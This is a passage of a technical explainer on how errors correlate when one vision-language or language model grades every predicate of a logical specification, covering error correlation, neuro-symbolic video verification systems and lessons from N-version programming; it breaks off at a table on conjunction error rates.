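# Correlated grading errors when one model scores every predicate in a specification

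## What does it mean for one model to grade every predicate?

A specification states precisely what a system must do or must never do. Engineers often write one as a logical formula, which joins simple yes-or-no statements with words such as "and", "not" and "always". Formal verification, the branch of computer science that checks systems against such formulas, developed around hardware and software, where a program can read the truth of each statement directly from memory. A program can't do this for a photograph of a kitchen or a chatbot's reply, so developers ask a machine-learning model whether each statement holds, and they commonly use one model for all of them. Its mistakes on different statements then tend to fall on the same photographs or replies. When they do, multiplying the reliabilities of the formula's parts gives the wrong reliability for the whole, sometimes by orders of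 magnitude.

### A kitchen, a photograph and some glare

Suppose a household robot must tidy a kitchen, leaving the stove off, the cup on the counter and nothing near the table edge. When it finishes, a camera takes one picture, and low sun through the window puts glare across part of it. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text, judges all three requirements from that picture.

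An *atom* is a predicate that the formula does not break down further and that a model grades directly, such as "the stove is off". The *grader* is the model that scores atoms. An *item* is one thing under assessment: here the picture, elsewhere perhaps a video, a reply or an episode of behaviour. A *verdict* is the grader's answer on one atom for one item, either a plain yes or no or a score between 0 and 1. The robot's specification is then a conjunction of three atoms,

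$$\text{stove off} \;\wedge\; \text{cup on counter} \;\wedge\; \text{table edge clear},$$

where ∧ stands for "and", so that the whole is true only when every part is.

The last requirement, "nothing near the edge", contains an implicit quantifier. It means that for all objects on the table, the object is not near the edge, or equivalently, that there does not exist an object near the edge. When the table holds finitely many objects, "for all" is a long "and", and "there exists" is a long "or". If the objects are a knife, a plate and a jar, the designer can ask the grader one question ("is the edge clear?") or one question per object. Asking per object increases the number of atoms from three to five, but all five verdicts still come from the same picture, with the same patch of glare.

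A score such as 0.9 can be a probability, meaning a 90% chance that the stove is off, or it can be a degree of truth. A degree of truth makes little sense for whether a stove is off but some sense for "near the edge", since a jar can be more or less near. The two readings suggest different arithmetic for "and". If the three atoms score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, multiplying gives 0.684, taking the minimum gives 0.8 and averaging gives 0.883. With a pass mark of 0.7, the robot fails under multiplication and passes under the other two rules. Multiplication and the minimum are both what logicians call t-norms, and when the scores are probabilities, each is right only under a particular assumption about how the atoms depend on each other.

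A grader is *calibrated* on an atom if its scores match how often the atom holds. For example, the atom should hold in about 90% of the pictures where the grader scores it near 0.9. Calibration applies to each atom separately, so perfect calibration on the stove and on the cup doesn't determine how often both atoms hold when both score 0.9. Both hold 81% of the time if the mistakes are independent, and 90% if the mistakes always fall on the same pictures.

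A *false accept* is a verdict that an atom holds when it does not, as when glare hides a small flame and the grader answers that the stove is off. A *false reject* is a verdict that an atom fails when it holds, as when glare hides a cup that is on the counter and the grader misses it. An atom's *error indicator* is 1 for a given item if the verdict is a false accept or a false reject, and 0 if the verdict is correct. Two error indicators are *independent* if learning that one verdict is wrong does not change the chance that the other is wrong. The share of pictures with both verdicts wrong equals the product of the shares with each verdict wrong if and only if the indicators are independent.

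Suppose someone labels 1,000 such pictures by hand and compares the labels with the grader's yes-or-no verdicts. The counts below are invented.

| | Cup verdict right | Cup verdict wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove verdict right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Stove verdict wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The grader is wrong about each atom in 10% of pictures. Independence would put both errors together in 1% of them, or 10 pictures, and the table has 50. *Error correlation*, or phi, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two error indicators across items. Write $p_S$ and $p_C$ for the error rates on stove and cup, and $p_{SC}$ for the share of pictures with both verdicts wrong:

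$$\phi=\frac{p_{SC}-p_S\,p_C}{\sqrt{p_S(1-p_S)\,p_C(1-p_C)}}=\frac{0.05-0.01}{0.09}\approx 0.44.$$

Phi is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide, which requires the two error rates to be equal. A negative phi means the grader tends to get one atom right where it gets the other wrong. If glare accounts for most of the 50 double failures, the glare pictures are a *shared blind spot*, a set of items on which one grader is likely to be wrong about many atoms at once.

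An *independence estimate* is an error rate for a whole formula, calculated by multiplying per-atom rates as if errors were independent. If the table-edge atom also has a 10% error rate, this method gives all three verdicts right in 72.9% of pictures and all three wrong in one picture per thousand. If every double failure in the table were a triple failure, the estimate for triple failures would be fifty times too small. A *formula-level error* is a wrong verdict on the whole formula, which a wrong verdict on one atom doesn't always cause. If the cup is on the floor and the grader correctly reports it, a false accept on the stove does not make the overall verdict wrong, because the specification fails either way.

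### Questions, distances and written criteria

The robot's grader answers questions, and NeuS-V, a system for checking whether an AI-generated video matches its prompt, shows how an answer becomes a number. Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, asked a vision-language model whether a given atom was present in a short run of frames and allowed only Yes or No in reply. Before it answers, such a model assigns a raw number, a logit, to every word or word-piece (token) it could produce next, and a standard function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The score for atom $p_i$ on frames $\mathcal F$ is the probability of the answer's tokens $t_1,\dots,t_k$:

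$$c_i=P(t_1\mid \mathcal F,p_i)\times P(t_2\mid t_1;\,\mathcal F,p_i)\times\cdots\times P(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1};\,\mathcal F,p_i).$$

Each factor in this product is conditional on the tokens before it, so the formula holds however strongly the tokens depend on one another.

To calibrate the scores, Sharan and colleagues built 40,000 image-caption pairs, some with the right caption and some with a caption from another image, and looked for the threshold that gave the most correct answers. This procedure counts right and wrong answers one caption at a time, so it doesn't show whether wrong answers tend to occur on the same image.

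*NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to questions about long videos, again taking scores from the model's Yes and No logits, and ran the network once for each atom on each stretch of frames. *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead encodes the frames once, stores the result and scores the text of every atom against it in a single batch. This helped cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 13, while accuracy held or improved. The atoms already shared the same visual encoding in *NeuS-QA*, because a fixed vision encoder produces the same output each time it receives the same frames.

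An embedding encoder works without questions. It turns an image into a list of numbers, an embedding, in such a way that similar scenes land close together. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, built a logic directly on those distances. A predicate in Embedding Temporal Logic consists of a set of target embeddings, a distance function $d$, a threshold $\epsilon$, a direction of comparison and a rule for combining distances when there are several targets. With the minimum as that rule, the predicate holds at time $t$ when

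$$\min_{z_g\in \text{targets}} d(z_t,z_g)\le\epsilon ,$$

where $z_t$ is the embedding of what the camera sees at that moment. For the kitchen, someone would supply reference pictures with the stove off, others with the cup on the counter, and so on.

In Kapoor and colleagues' worked example, a robot gripper must never be holding an object. The distances to the "not grasped" pictures over four time steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409, so the last step breaks the rule by 0.018. The result therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which they set for each predicate using labelled recordings, either to balance the two kinds of error or, with conformal prediction, to keep missed detections rare. On a simple navigation task, the conformal threshold raised the share of true events that the monitor caught from 0.83 to 0.93, but lowered the share of its detections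 that were correct from 0.87 to 0.79. On real robot recordings, the monitor matched the true state of each frame 94% of the time, against 57% for a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B. It got the order of events right in four of five episodes and failed in one whose phases overlapped in the embedding space.

Every predicate at time $t$ uses the same $z_t$, so glare that moves $z_t$ changes its distance to both the stove pictures and the cup pictures. The sharing here is about as direct as it can be, because no question-and-answer step comes between the image and the verdict.

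Written criteria are the usual tool when the item being graded is a piece of text. *FVScore* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects generated videos and reports what went wrong in them. To compare its reports with those of rival systems, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, a video, two anonymous reports and four criteria: factual accuracy, grounding in specific moments, coverage of the prompt's requirements and helpfulness. The judge returned a win, tie or loss on each criterion, and the researchers swapped the order of the reports to offset any preference for the one shown first. Swapping cannot help if the judge misreads the video, because all four verdicts on a pair depend on that reading.

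### Where independence enters

A grader that scores atoms has not yet scored a formula. The step between the two is clearest in a family of video-checking systems, most of them from the University of Texas at Austin, which write their specifications in temporal logic. This adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". "Always" requires a condition at every step, so it is a "for all" over moments; "eventually" requires it at one step at least, which makes it a "there exists". "A until B" requires that B happens at some step and that A holds at every step before it. (Some of the video papers add that B must then stay true, which the standard definition does not ask for.)

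The first of these systems dates from 2023. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2023), in *Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification*, took frames from a video at regular intervals and had an object-detection model, Grounded-SAM, score each atom on each frame. A fitted curve $\mathcal M$ turned the raw scores into estimated accuracies. For each frame they then created one state for every combination of true and false atoms, so that three atoms give eight states, and assigned to state $k$ of frame $j$ the probability

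$$\mathbb P_{j,k}=\prod_{p_i}\mathcal M\big(M_V(\mathcal F_j,p_i)\big),$$

where $M_V(\mathcal F_j,p_i)$ is the detector's score for atom $p_i$ on frame $\mathcal F_j$, and one minus the factor replaces it wherever the state makes the atom false. With the kitchen scores from before, the state in which all is well gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, and the state in which only the stove is wrong gets 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.076.

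A path through the video consists of one state per frame, and its probability is the product of those states' probabilities. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all paths that satisfy the formula. Only one path satisfies the rule "never show faces", the one with no face in any frame. One college's introductory video had a 0.7% probability of satisfying this rule. Twenty frames that each had a 78% chance of being free of faces would give about the same figure.

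Choi, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding*, kept the construction in a system they called NSVS-TL. Their probability for the combination $\omega$ of atoms at frame $t$ is

$$\mathbb P_{t,\omega}=\prod_{p_k} g\big(f_v(\mathcal F_t,p_k);\gamma_{fp},\gamma_{tp}\big),$$

again with one minus the factor for a negated atom. Here $f_v$ is the detector and $g$ the calibration function, which returns 0 below one threshold, 1 above another and a smooth curve in between. NeuS-V writes the same rule as the chance of moving from state $q$ to state $q'$:

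$$\delta(q,q')=\prod_{i\,\text{true in}\,q'}C_i^\star\;\times\prod_{i\,\text{false in}\,q'}\big(1-C_i^\star\big),$$

where $C_i^\star$ is the calibrated score of atom $i$, so that an atom contributes the score itself if it is true in $q'$ and one minus the score if it is false. The NeuS-V paper works through a driving video with five atoms. One state has a probability of 0.72, the product of the scores for "car driving", "clear day", "cyclist turns" and "cyclist avoids obstacle" and of one minus the score for "cyclist signals turn". Three of those five atoms are about one cyclist, who takes up a small part of the frame. A model that fails to see the cyclist has three chances to be wrong, and the formula treats them as three separate accidents.

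These products require the grader's errors to be independent. Suppose the grader answers yes to two atoms in an image. Both atoms hold exactly when neither yes is a mistake. Multiplying the two scores gives the chance of that only if, among images with those scores, a mistake on one atom is no more common when the grader is wrong about the other. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the vision model performs as well on new data as on the validation set, but that assumption concerns each score separately.

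Probabilities are also multiplied across time, which is easy to miss in the notation. The right-hand side of the NeuS-V formula contains the next state $q'$ but not the current state $q$. The two earlier systems likewise give every state of the previous frame the same chance of leading to a given new one. The result has the form of a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends on the present one, but here the next state does not depend on the current one. If a smear on the lens fools the grader in consecutive frames, the calculation treats those errors as independent.

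It is hard to say how much harm this did in practice. In the 2023 work, about 90% of the videos that passed a cut-off of 0.5 satisfied the privacy rules, and the search found over 80% of the videos that satisfied them. Yang and colleagues also grouped driving clips by computed probability, compared each group's computed probability with the share of its clips that truly satisfied the specification, and reported only small gaps. This tests formula-level calibration and is evidence that the product need not fail badly. But the test was mild, because the driving specifications used four atoms over ten frames, and many of the multiplications were trivial because scores above 0.64 became exactly 1 and scores below 0.38 exactly 0. With this rounding, the calculation also leaves out any mistake that the detector makes with high confidence.

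In robot control the arithmetic turned into a promise. Yang, Neary and Topcu (2024), in *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, had a robot arm clear red blocks off a table without ever removing a yellow one. Grounded-SAM scored the conditions, a score above 0.45 counted as true and one below 0.2 as false, and anything in between made the arm wait. On a set of driving images, the decided answers were right at least 97.5% of the time. The paper's theorem then bounds the probability that the controller obeys its specification from below by

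$$\min(p_t,p_f)^{N_{max}},$$

where $p_t$ and $p_f$ are the accuracies of the "true" and "false" answers and $N_{max}$ is the largest number of checks in one run. For a run with three checks this gives 0.975³, or about 0.927. The exponent is sound if errors are independent or tend to coincide, and fails if they tend to avoid one another. The paper makes neither condition an explicit assumption. It does assume that the validation images resemble the task, and then carries the figure from street scenes over to coloured blocks.

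The current systems in this line, NeuS-QA and RT-NeuS, still pass atom scores to the same kind of automaton and model checker. *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* (2026) also uses temporal-logic formulas as a checkable objective for reinforcement learning, so errors in the atoms can affect what a model learns as well as its score.

FVScore checks each proposition separately, without multiplying confidences or computing a joint probability. For "always" it averages the confidence over the frames, for "eventually" it takes the maximum, and for "until" it takes the minimum confidence that the first condition held before the second came about. The final score is the average over propositions. Do and colleagues argue that multiplying confidences across frames is brittle, because one local mistake can pull the whole score towards zero. They found that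 most NeuS-V scores on their benchmark fell between 0 and 0.2, and that doubling the number of frames cut its correlation with human ratings to about 0.1. When they put the original strict operators into their own system, its correlation with human ratings of how well a video matched its prompt fell from 0.550 to 0.091, and from 0.558 to 0.368 on an older benchmark of simpler prompts.

These large drops are a good reason not to multiply if the aim is to predict what people think of a video. They are weaker evidence about dependence between errors, because taking the strict minimum over frames would also give a video a low score for one bad frame, without assuming independence. Averaging has trouble with extra frames too. With four times as many, FVScore's own correlation fell to 0.277. The expected value of an average is the same whether or not the errors coincide, but the average is not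 the probability that the specification holds, which a safety case would need. If a stove is on in one frame out of a hundred, "always off" scores 0.99 even with a perfect grader.

### Truths, verdicts and errors

Events in the kitchen can make the truth values of two predicates correlated. If the robot's battery dies halfway through the job, the stove stays on and the cup stays on the floor. Over many evenings, the predicates about the stove and the cup will hold together and fail together, whether or not anyone photographs the kitchen. A human inspector who made no errors would find the same pattern.

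We can measure the correlation between verdicts from the grader's output alone, without knowing any true answers. In the FVScore comparison, for example, the same one of the five rival systems lost by the widest margin on accuracy, grounding, coverage and helpfulness, and the same two came closest on all four. These margins are consistent with two explanations. A good report may be good in every respect, in which case the true answers are correlated and the judge is grading correctly, or the judge may be applying one overall assessment to all four criteria.

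Measuring correlated errors requires the true answers as well as the verdicts, because an error indicator compares a verdict with the truth. Suppose that whether the stove is off is independent of where the cup is. On the glare pictures, the grader misses the flame and answers yes to "the stove is off", and it misses the cup and answers no to "the cup is on the counter". A table of verdicts would show a disagreement, but both verdicts are wrong, so both error indicators are 1.

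## Why would one model's errors fall on the same items?

In the invented table of 1,000 kitchen pictures, the grader was wrong about both the stove and the cup in 50, where independence would give 10. Two mechanisms could produce the excess. Some pictures may be hard, so that the grader is likely to err on any atom it checks in them. Or all pictures may be equally hard, but a chance slip within one reply makes several verdicts wrong at once. The law of total covariance splits the dependence between two errors into these two parts.

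### Chance slips and hard pictures

Let $X$ be an item drawn at random, and let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the error indicators of two atoms. A language model's output is usually partly random, so its verdict on the same item can change between calls. Each atom therefore has an error probability on each item, $e_A(x)=P(E_A=1\mid X=x)$, with $e_B(x)$ defined likewise.

The covariance of two error indicators is the chance that both are 1 minus the product of their separate chances, which is the numerator of phi. On a single item $x$, this definition rearranges to

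$$P(\text{both wrong}\mid x)=\mathrm{Cov}(E_A,E_B\mid x)+e_A(x)\,e_B(x).$$

Averaging both sides over all items gives the overall rate of double errors. Subtracting the product of the two overall error rates then leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(E_A,E_B)=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(E_A,E_B\mid X)\big]}_{\text{within items}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(e_A(X),\,e_B(X)\big)}_{\text{across items}}.$$

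The within-item term measures whether errors on different atoms occur together when the same picture is graded repeatedly. It is positive if the runs that get the stove wrong also tend to get the cup wrong. This can easily happen when the grader checks every atom in one reply, because each word it writes depends on the words before it. If the reply opens with "the kitchen looks tidy", the later verdicts tend to agree with it. Using a separate call for each atom, with fresh random draws, removes this term because the randomness in the stove call can't affect the cup call.

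Separate calls don't change the across-item term. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pictures have glare, and the grader errs on each atom with probability 0.7 in those and 1/30 in the other 900. Even with a fresh call for every atom, the expected number of double errors is 100 × 0.7² = 49 among the glare pictures and 900 × (1/30)² = 1 among the rest. The total of 50, with 100 errors on each atom, reproduces the original table and its phi of 0.44. If the 50 had instead come from slips within single replies, on pictures that were all equally hard, separate calls would have cut them to 10. We can distinguish these cases by making repeated calls on the same pictures, but not from the table alone.

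Repeating each call and taking a majority vote makes the correlation worse here. On the glare pictures the wrong answer is the more likely one, so a vote over enough calls gets nearly all of them wrong and nearly all the other pictures right. The error rate on each atom is again 10%, but the double errors rise from 50 to 100 and phi rises from 0.44 to 1.

Some graders are deterministic. An embedding encoder with a threshold returns the same verdict on an item every time, so each error probability is 0 or 1, the within-item term is zero and all the dependence lies across items. Probability still applies because the next item is unknown. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains this for ordinary programs. Although a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault, nobody knows which input will come next.

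### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers worked out the across-item term in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same requirements, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers had long multiplied failure rates for redundant hardware and were tempted to do the same for redundant software.

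Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed what that multiplication assumes. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might have written the program, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them whose version fails on input $x$. If we pick two versions independently from this population, then on a random input

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb E[\theta(X)^2]=\big(\mathbb E[\theta(X)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big).$$

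The variance is zero only if every input that can come up is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that don't influence each other. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If we choose the condition at random and toss both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

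A low error rate therefore doesn't show that a grader's errors are independent. If a poor grader makes a separate call for each atom and errs on 30% of calls for every picture, its errors are independent. A very good grader has strongly dependent errors if its few errors all fall on pictures with glare.

Small variations in difficulty can matter a lot when errors are rare. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example where no program fails on about 99% of inputs, at most a tenth of programs fail on any one input, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A vote among five versions then lowers the failure rate about a hundredfold, but if failures were independent, it would lower it more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, where five would be enough under independence. They chose this distribution for illustration because there was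 almost no data on how difficulty varies in practice.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then all 27 ran on the same million random tests. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests.

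More than one version failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 predicted by multiplying the individual failure rates. Eight versions failed together on two tests. Knight and Leveson's test statistic for independence was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Some pairs were far more dependent than the total suggests. One Virginia version failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine version failed on all of them, although it failed only 936 times in total. If their failures were independent, we would expect about 0.3 shared failures. Phi for this pair is about 0.59. The two programmers had worked at different universities. The faults that Knight and Leveson describe look like mistakes that the problem makes likely. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the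 arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the vertex at one end, which makes the angle zero instead of 180 degrees.

The versions in Eckhardt and Lee's model come from one population, so one function $\theta$ describes them all and the extra term is a variance, which is never negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use deliberately different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function. In the notation that Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, use to restate the result,

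$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb E[\Theta_A]\,\mathbb E[\Theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\Theta_A,\Theta_B),$$

where $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ are the failure probabilities of the two methods on a random input. The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independence.

This is the across-item term with programs in place of atoms. There is no within-item term because the teams work independently. Littlewood and Miller's version fits two atoms under one grader better than Eckhardt and Lee's does, because the grader can have different error probabilities for the stove and the cup on the same picture. The theory therefore doesn't determine the sign of the correlation between the two atoms' errors.

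Knight and Leveson's experiment applies only partly here. The 27 programs had separate authors but solved the same problem, whereas the atoms in a specification pose different problems to the same model. The result is good evidence that a shared input can make errors strongly dependent without any shared mechanism, but it doesn't provide an estimate of phi between errors on an atom about a stove and errors on an atom about a cup.

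### A hundred calls on each prompt

Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) tested the split between the two terms on language models in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*. They took 20 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of user requests and model responses with safety labels, and asked eight model configurations whether each response was unsafe. Each configuration answered each prompt 100 times.

For every pair of configurations, they calculated phi between the answers across each prompt's 100 calls, then averaged it over prompts. These averages lay between −0.10 and 0.15. When they pooled all 2,000 calls across prompts instead, phi reached 0.69. They also tested whether all eight sets of answers were jointly independent on each prompt, by comparing a measure of total dependence with its value after shuffling each configuration's calls. The test rejected independence on one of the 20 prompts,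 as expected by chance alone at the 5% level they used.

These are correlations between graders' answers. Within one prompt the correct answer is fixed, so the correlation between two graders' errors is the same as the correlation between their answers. Across prompts the correct answer varies, so the 0.69 partly reflects graders agreeing because they are both right, as well as any errors they share.

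The experiment supports the claim that fresh calls behave independently once the item is fixed, and become dependent when the items vary. But in the experiment several graders answered one question, whereas with a specification one grader answers several, so the results don't measure how strongly one grader's errors cluster across atoms.

### What one grader's verdicts have in common

For the across-item term to be large, something about an item has to raise the error probability on several atoms at once. With pictures, the most direct route is the image encoder. A vision-language model commonly passes the picture through an encoder and then through a small network, the connector, which turns the encoder's output into a form the language model can read. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, studied three models of this design and point out that the prompt has no effect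 on the image embeddings before or after the connector. Any detail that disappears in these steps has disappeared for every atom, and a new call won't bring it back. (A grader that cropped and re-encoded the picture for each atom would escape this.)

*CLIP-blind pairs* illustrate such a loss. CLIP is an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and many vision-language models use it or a relative. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically but that a second encoder, trained on images alone, places far apart. It used 150 such pairs to write 300 simple questions about visible differences, such as which way a dog is facing. Each question went to the model in a separate call, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

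People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini did worse than that. A model can do worse than chance because, when it can't distinguish the two images in a pair, it tends to give the same answer for both, and that answer is always wrong for one of them.

The same work found that models built on CLIP inherit its weaknesses. Across nine kinds of visual question, including orientation, counting and position, CLIP's scores had a correlation above 0.7 with those of two models that use it, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. This correlation is across kinds of question, so it doesn't directly show which pictures will cause errors. A grader that is equally bad at orientation on every picture has a high error rate but, by Eckhardt and Lee's argument, no covariance across items. The blind pairs are more relevant because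 they are particular images whose encoding is ambiguous.

Li and colleagues looked for lost information further along, in the connector. They trained a separate network to reconstruct each patch of the encoder's output from the connector's output. The patches it reconstructed badly helped predict which questions the models got wrong. In one photograph of a row of numbers, LLaVA misread the fifth number, and several of the worst-reconstructed patches lay on that number. They also compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector, and many had changed. This measure is harder to interpret, because Qwen2.5-VL lost almost 90% of its neighbour rankings yet became better at finding similar bird pictures.

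These losses are local, so they correlate errors on atoms that depend on the same part of the picture. If the stove and the cup both lie under the glare, their errors will tend to coincide, while a verdict on the far end of the table may be unaffected. Other losses affect the whole picture. One of the three models compresses 576 image patches into 64 embeddings, and *Visual Funnel* (2025) identifies this kind of fixed budget as a bottleneck for small objects. If the camera is too far back, every object is small and every atom is harder to judge.

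The detail may also survive the encoder but be unusable by the language model. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) distinguishes information that a separate probe can recover from information that the language model can extract. A better-trained language model might be able to use the detail, but until then the atoms share the problem just as they would if the encoder had lost the detail.

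Crowded scenes are another source of difficulty. *Do Vision-and-Language Transformers Learn Grounded Predicate-Noun Dependencies?* (Nikolaus, Salin and colleagues, 2022) used images in which, for example, a man wears a hat and someone else wears glasses, and tested whether a model preferred "a man is wearing a hat" to "a man is wearing glasses". CLIP succeeded on 20% of test pairs, where chance is 25%. When the researchers cropped each image to the relevant person, it succeeded on 59%. The sentences hadn't changed, so the other people in the picture accounted for the difference. If a formula has several atoms of the form "this person is doing that", a crowded scene would make all of them harder to grade. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews later tests in which the performance of CLIP-style models still drops sharply when they must connect a property to the right object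 or resolve a spatial relation. The scores come from old models and shouldn't be read as the error rates of a current grader.

A grader can also see the details of an image and misread the scene. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated recognition errors from knowledge errors in four vision-language models by first checking whether the model recognised the thing in the picture. One model mistook Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City in Beijing. That mistake would cause errors on atoms about the building's name and city, but not its country. Another error occurred after a model had recognised a pale tussock moth. It gave the wrong native region, which is a single fact and needn't affect other atoms. Both kinds of error occurred in all four models, so we should expect some errors to affect several atoms and others only one. The study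 didn't measure how often several atoms fail on one image.

A single misreading of a text can cause errors on several predicates. Suppose a reply quotes a dangerous dose to warn against it, and the judge misses the warning. The judge will then wrongly accept "the reply recommends a dose" and wrongly reject "the reply warns the patient".

Other errors depend on the wording as well as the picture. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) altered images and questions in ways that preserved the right answer, and looked for cases where a model coped with either change alone but failed on the two together. It found 91 to 197 such failures per 1,000 combined tests. The method searches for failures, so this isn't a rate to expect in ordinary use, but it shows that a picture can be hard under one wording and manageable under another. That limits how much difficulty the atoms can share. However, where the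 models' output scores were available, adding the effects of the two changes predicted the failure in all but 16.5% of cases. In most of these cases, then, the altered image had some effect of its own, even if the model answered wrongly under only one wording.

A general leniency or strictness works differently, because it needn't vary between items at all. Take a grader that wrongly accepts atom $A$ in a fixed share $a_A$ of the items where it fails, and wrongly rejects it in a fixed share $r_A$ of the items where it holds. Writing $T_A$ for the true value of the atom, 1 or 0, and doing the same for $B$, the across-item term becomes

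$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_A,e_B)=(a_A-r_A)(a_B-r_B)\,\mathrm{Cov}(T_A,T_B).$$

A lenient grader's false-accept rate $a$ is higher than its false-reject rate $r$ on every atom, so correlation between truths produces correlation between errors. In the extreme case, a grader that always answers yes is wrong exactly when an atom fails, so if a flat battery leaves the stove on and the cup on the floor, it gets both wrong. For a more realistic grader the effect is small. With false-accept rates of 30%, false-reject rates of 5%, and two atoms that each hold half the time with a correlation of 0.8 between their truths, phi between the errors is only about 0.09. If the truths are independent, constant leniency adds no correlation between the errors.

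Leniency that depends on the item is different. Its best-known form is the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression of an item shifts the verdicts on its separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. He measured correlations between ratings, and inferred error from his judgement that the true correlations must be lower.

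The halo effect causes errors when the grader's overall impression of a reply conflicts with the facts. A polished reply with a wrong dose and a missing warning gets two false accepts, and a clumsy reply that gives the right dose and includes the warning gets two false rejects. Both cases raise phi. The grader also favours a polished reply with no faults, but this causes no errors.

In a language-model judge, a halo effect could arise in two ways. If the judge scores all the criteria in one reply, a high mark on the first can raise the others, though scoring each criterion in a separate call would prevent this. The judge could also respond to the polish of the text, and it would then do so in every call, even if the calls were separate.

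### Errors in opposite directions, and errors that avoid each other

Two errors can fall on the same item but in opposite directions, as with the missed flame and the missed cup. Suppose a door is closed and the specification has one atom for "the door is open" and another for "the door is closed". The errors on these atoms depend on how the grader goes wrong.

| What the grader does | "The door is open" | "The door is closed" | Wrong verdicts |
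|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the closed door for an open one | yes (false accept) | no (false reject) | 2 |
| Answers yes to both | yes (false accept) | yes (correct) | 1 |
| Answers no to both | no (correct) | no (false reject) | 1 |

If all the grader's errors are of the kind in the top row, the two error indicators always match and phi is 1, although the verdicts always disagree. A single shadow can cause both errors in an embedding grader, because shifting the embedding towards the "open" reference pictures may also shift it away from the "closed" ones.

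A grader that answers yes to everything has the opposite pattern. For every picture, exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong, so phi is −1 as long as the door is open in some pictures and closed in others. The same would happen with "the stove is on" and "the stove is not on" if a grader ignored the word "not". The leniency formula covers these cases too, because the truth values of the two statements have a correlation of −1.

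Errors on unrelated atoms can also be negatively correlated, as Littlewood and Miller described for programs. Suppose bright light makes a flame harder to see and a cup in a dark corner easier to see, and dim light does the reverse. Half the pictures are bright, with error probabilities of 18% for the stove and 2% for the cup, and the other half are dim, with these figures swapped. Each atom then has an error rate of 10%, but both verdicts are wrong in only 0.36% of pictures, compared with 1% if the errors were independent, and phi is about −0.07. With two error rates of 10%, the lowest possible phi is −0.11, reached when the errors never coincide.

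Phi ignores the direction of the errors, which can affect a formula's result. If the stove is on and the cup is on the floor, two false accepts pass a kitchen that should fail. If the stove is on and the cup is where it belongs, a false accept on the stove and a false reject on the cup still correctly fail the kitchen. Both cases count equally towards phi.

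## What does correlation do to the error rate of a conjunction?

When errors coincide, a conjunction can become more or less reliable, depending on which of its atoms are true. For example, suppose the grader from the invented table of 1,000 pictures is checking "the stove is off and the cup is on the counter", and is wrong about each atom in 10% of the pictures. The chance that both verdicts are wrong is the product of the error rates plus the covariance of the errors, here 0.01 + 0.04, or 5%. Suppose also that these figures are the same whatever the true state of the kitchen.

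| Which atoms hold | What produces a formula-level error | Independent errors | Errors as in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both verdicts are wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Both | At least one verdict is wrong | 19% | 15% |
| Only one | The verdict on the failing atom is wrong and the other is right | 9% | 5% |

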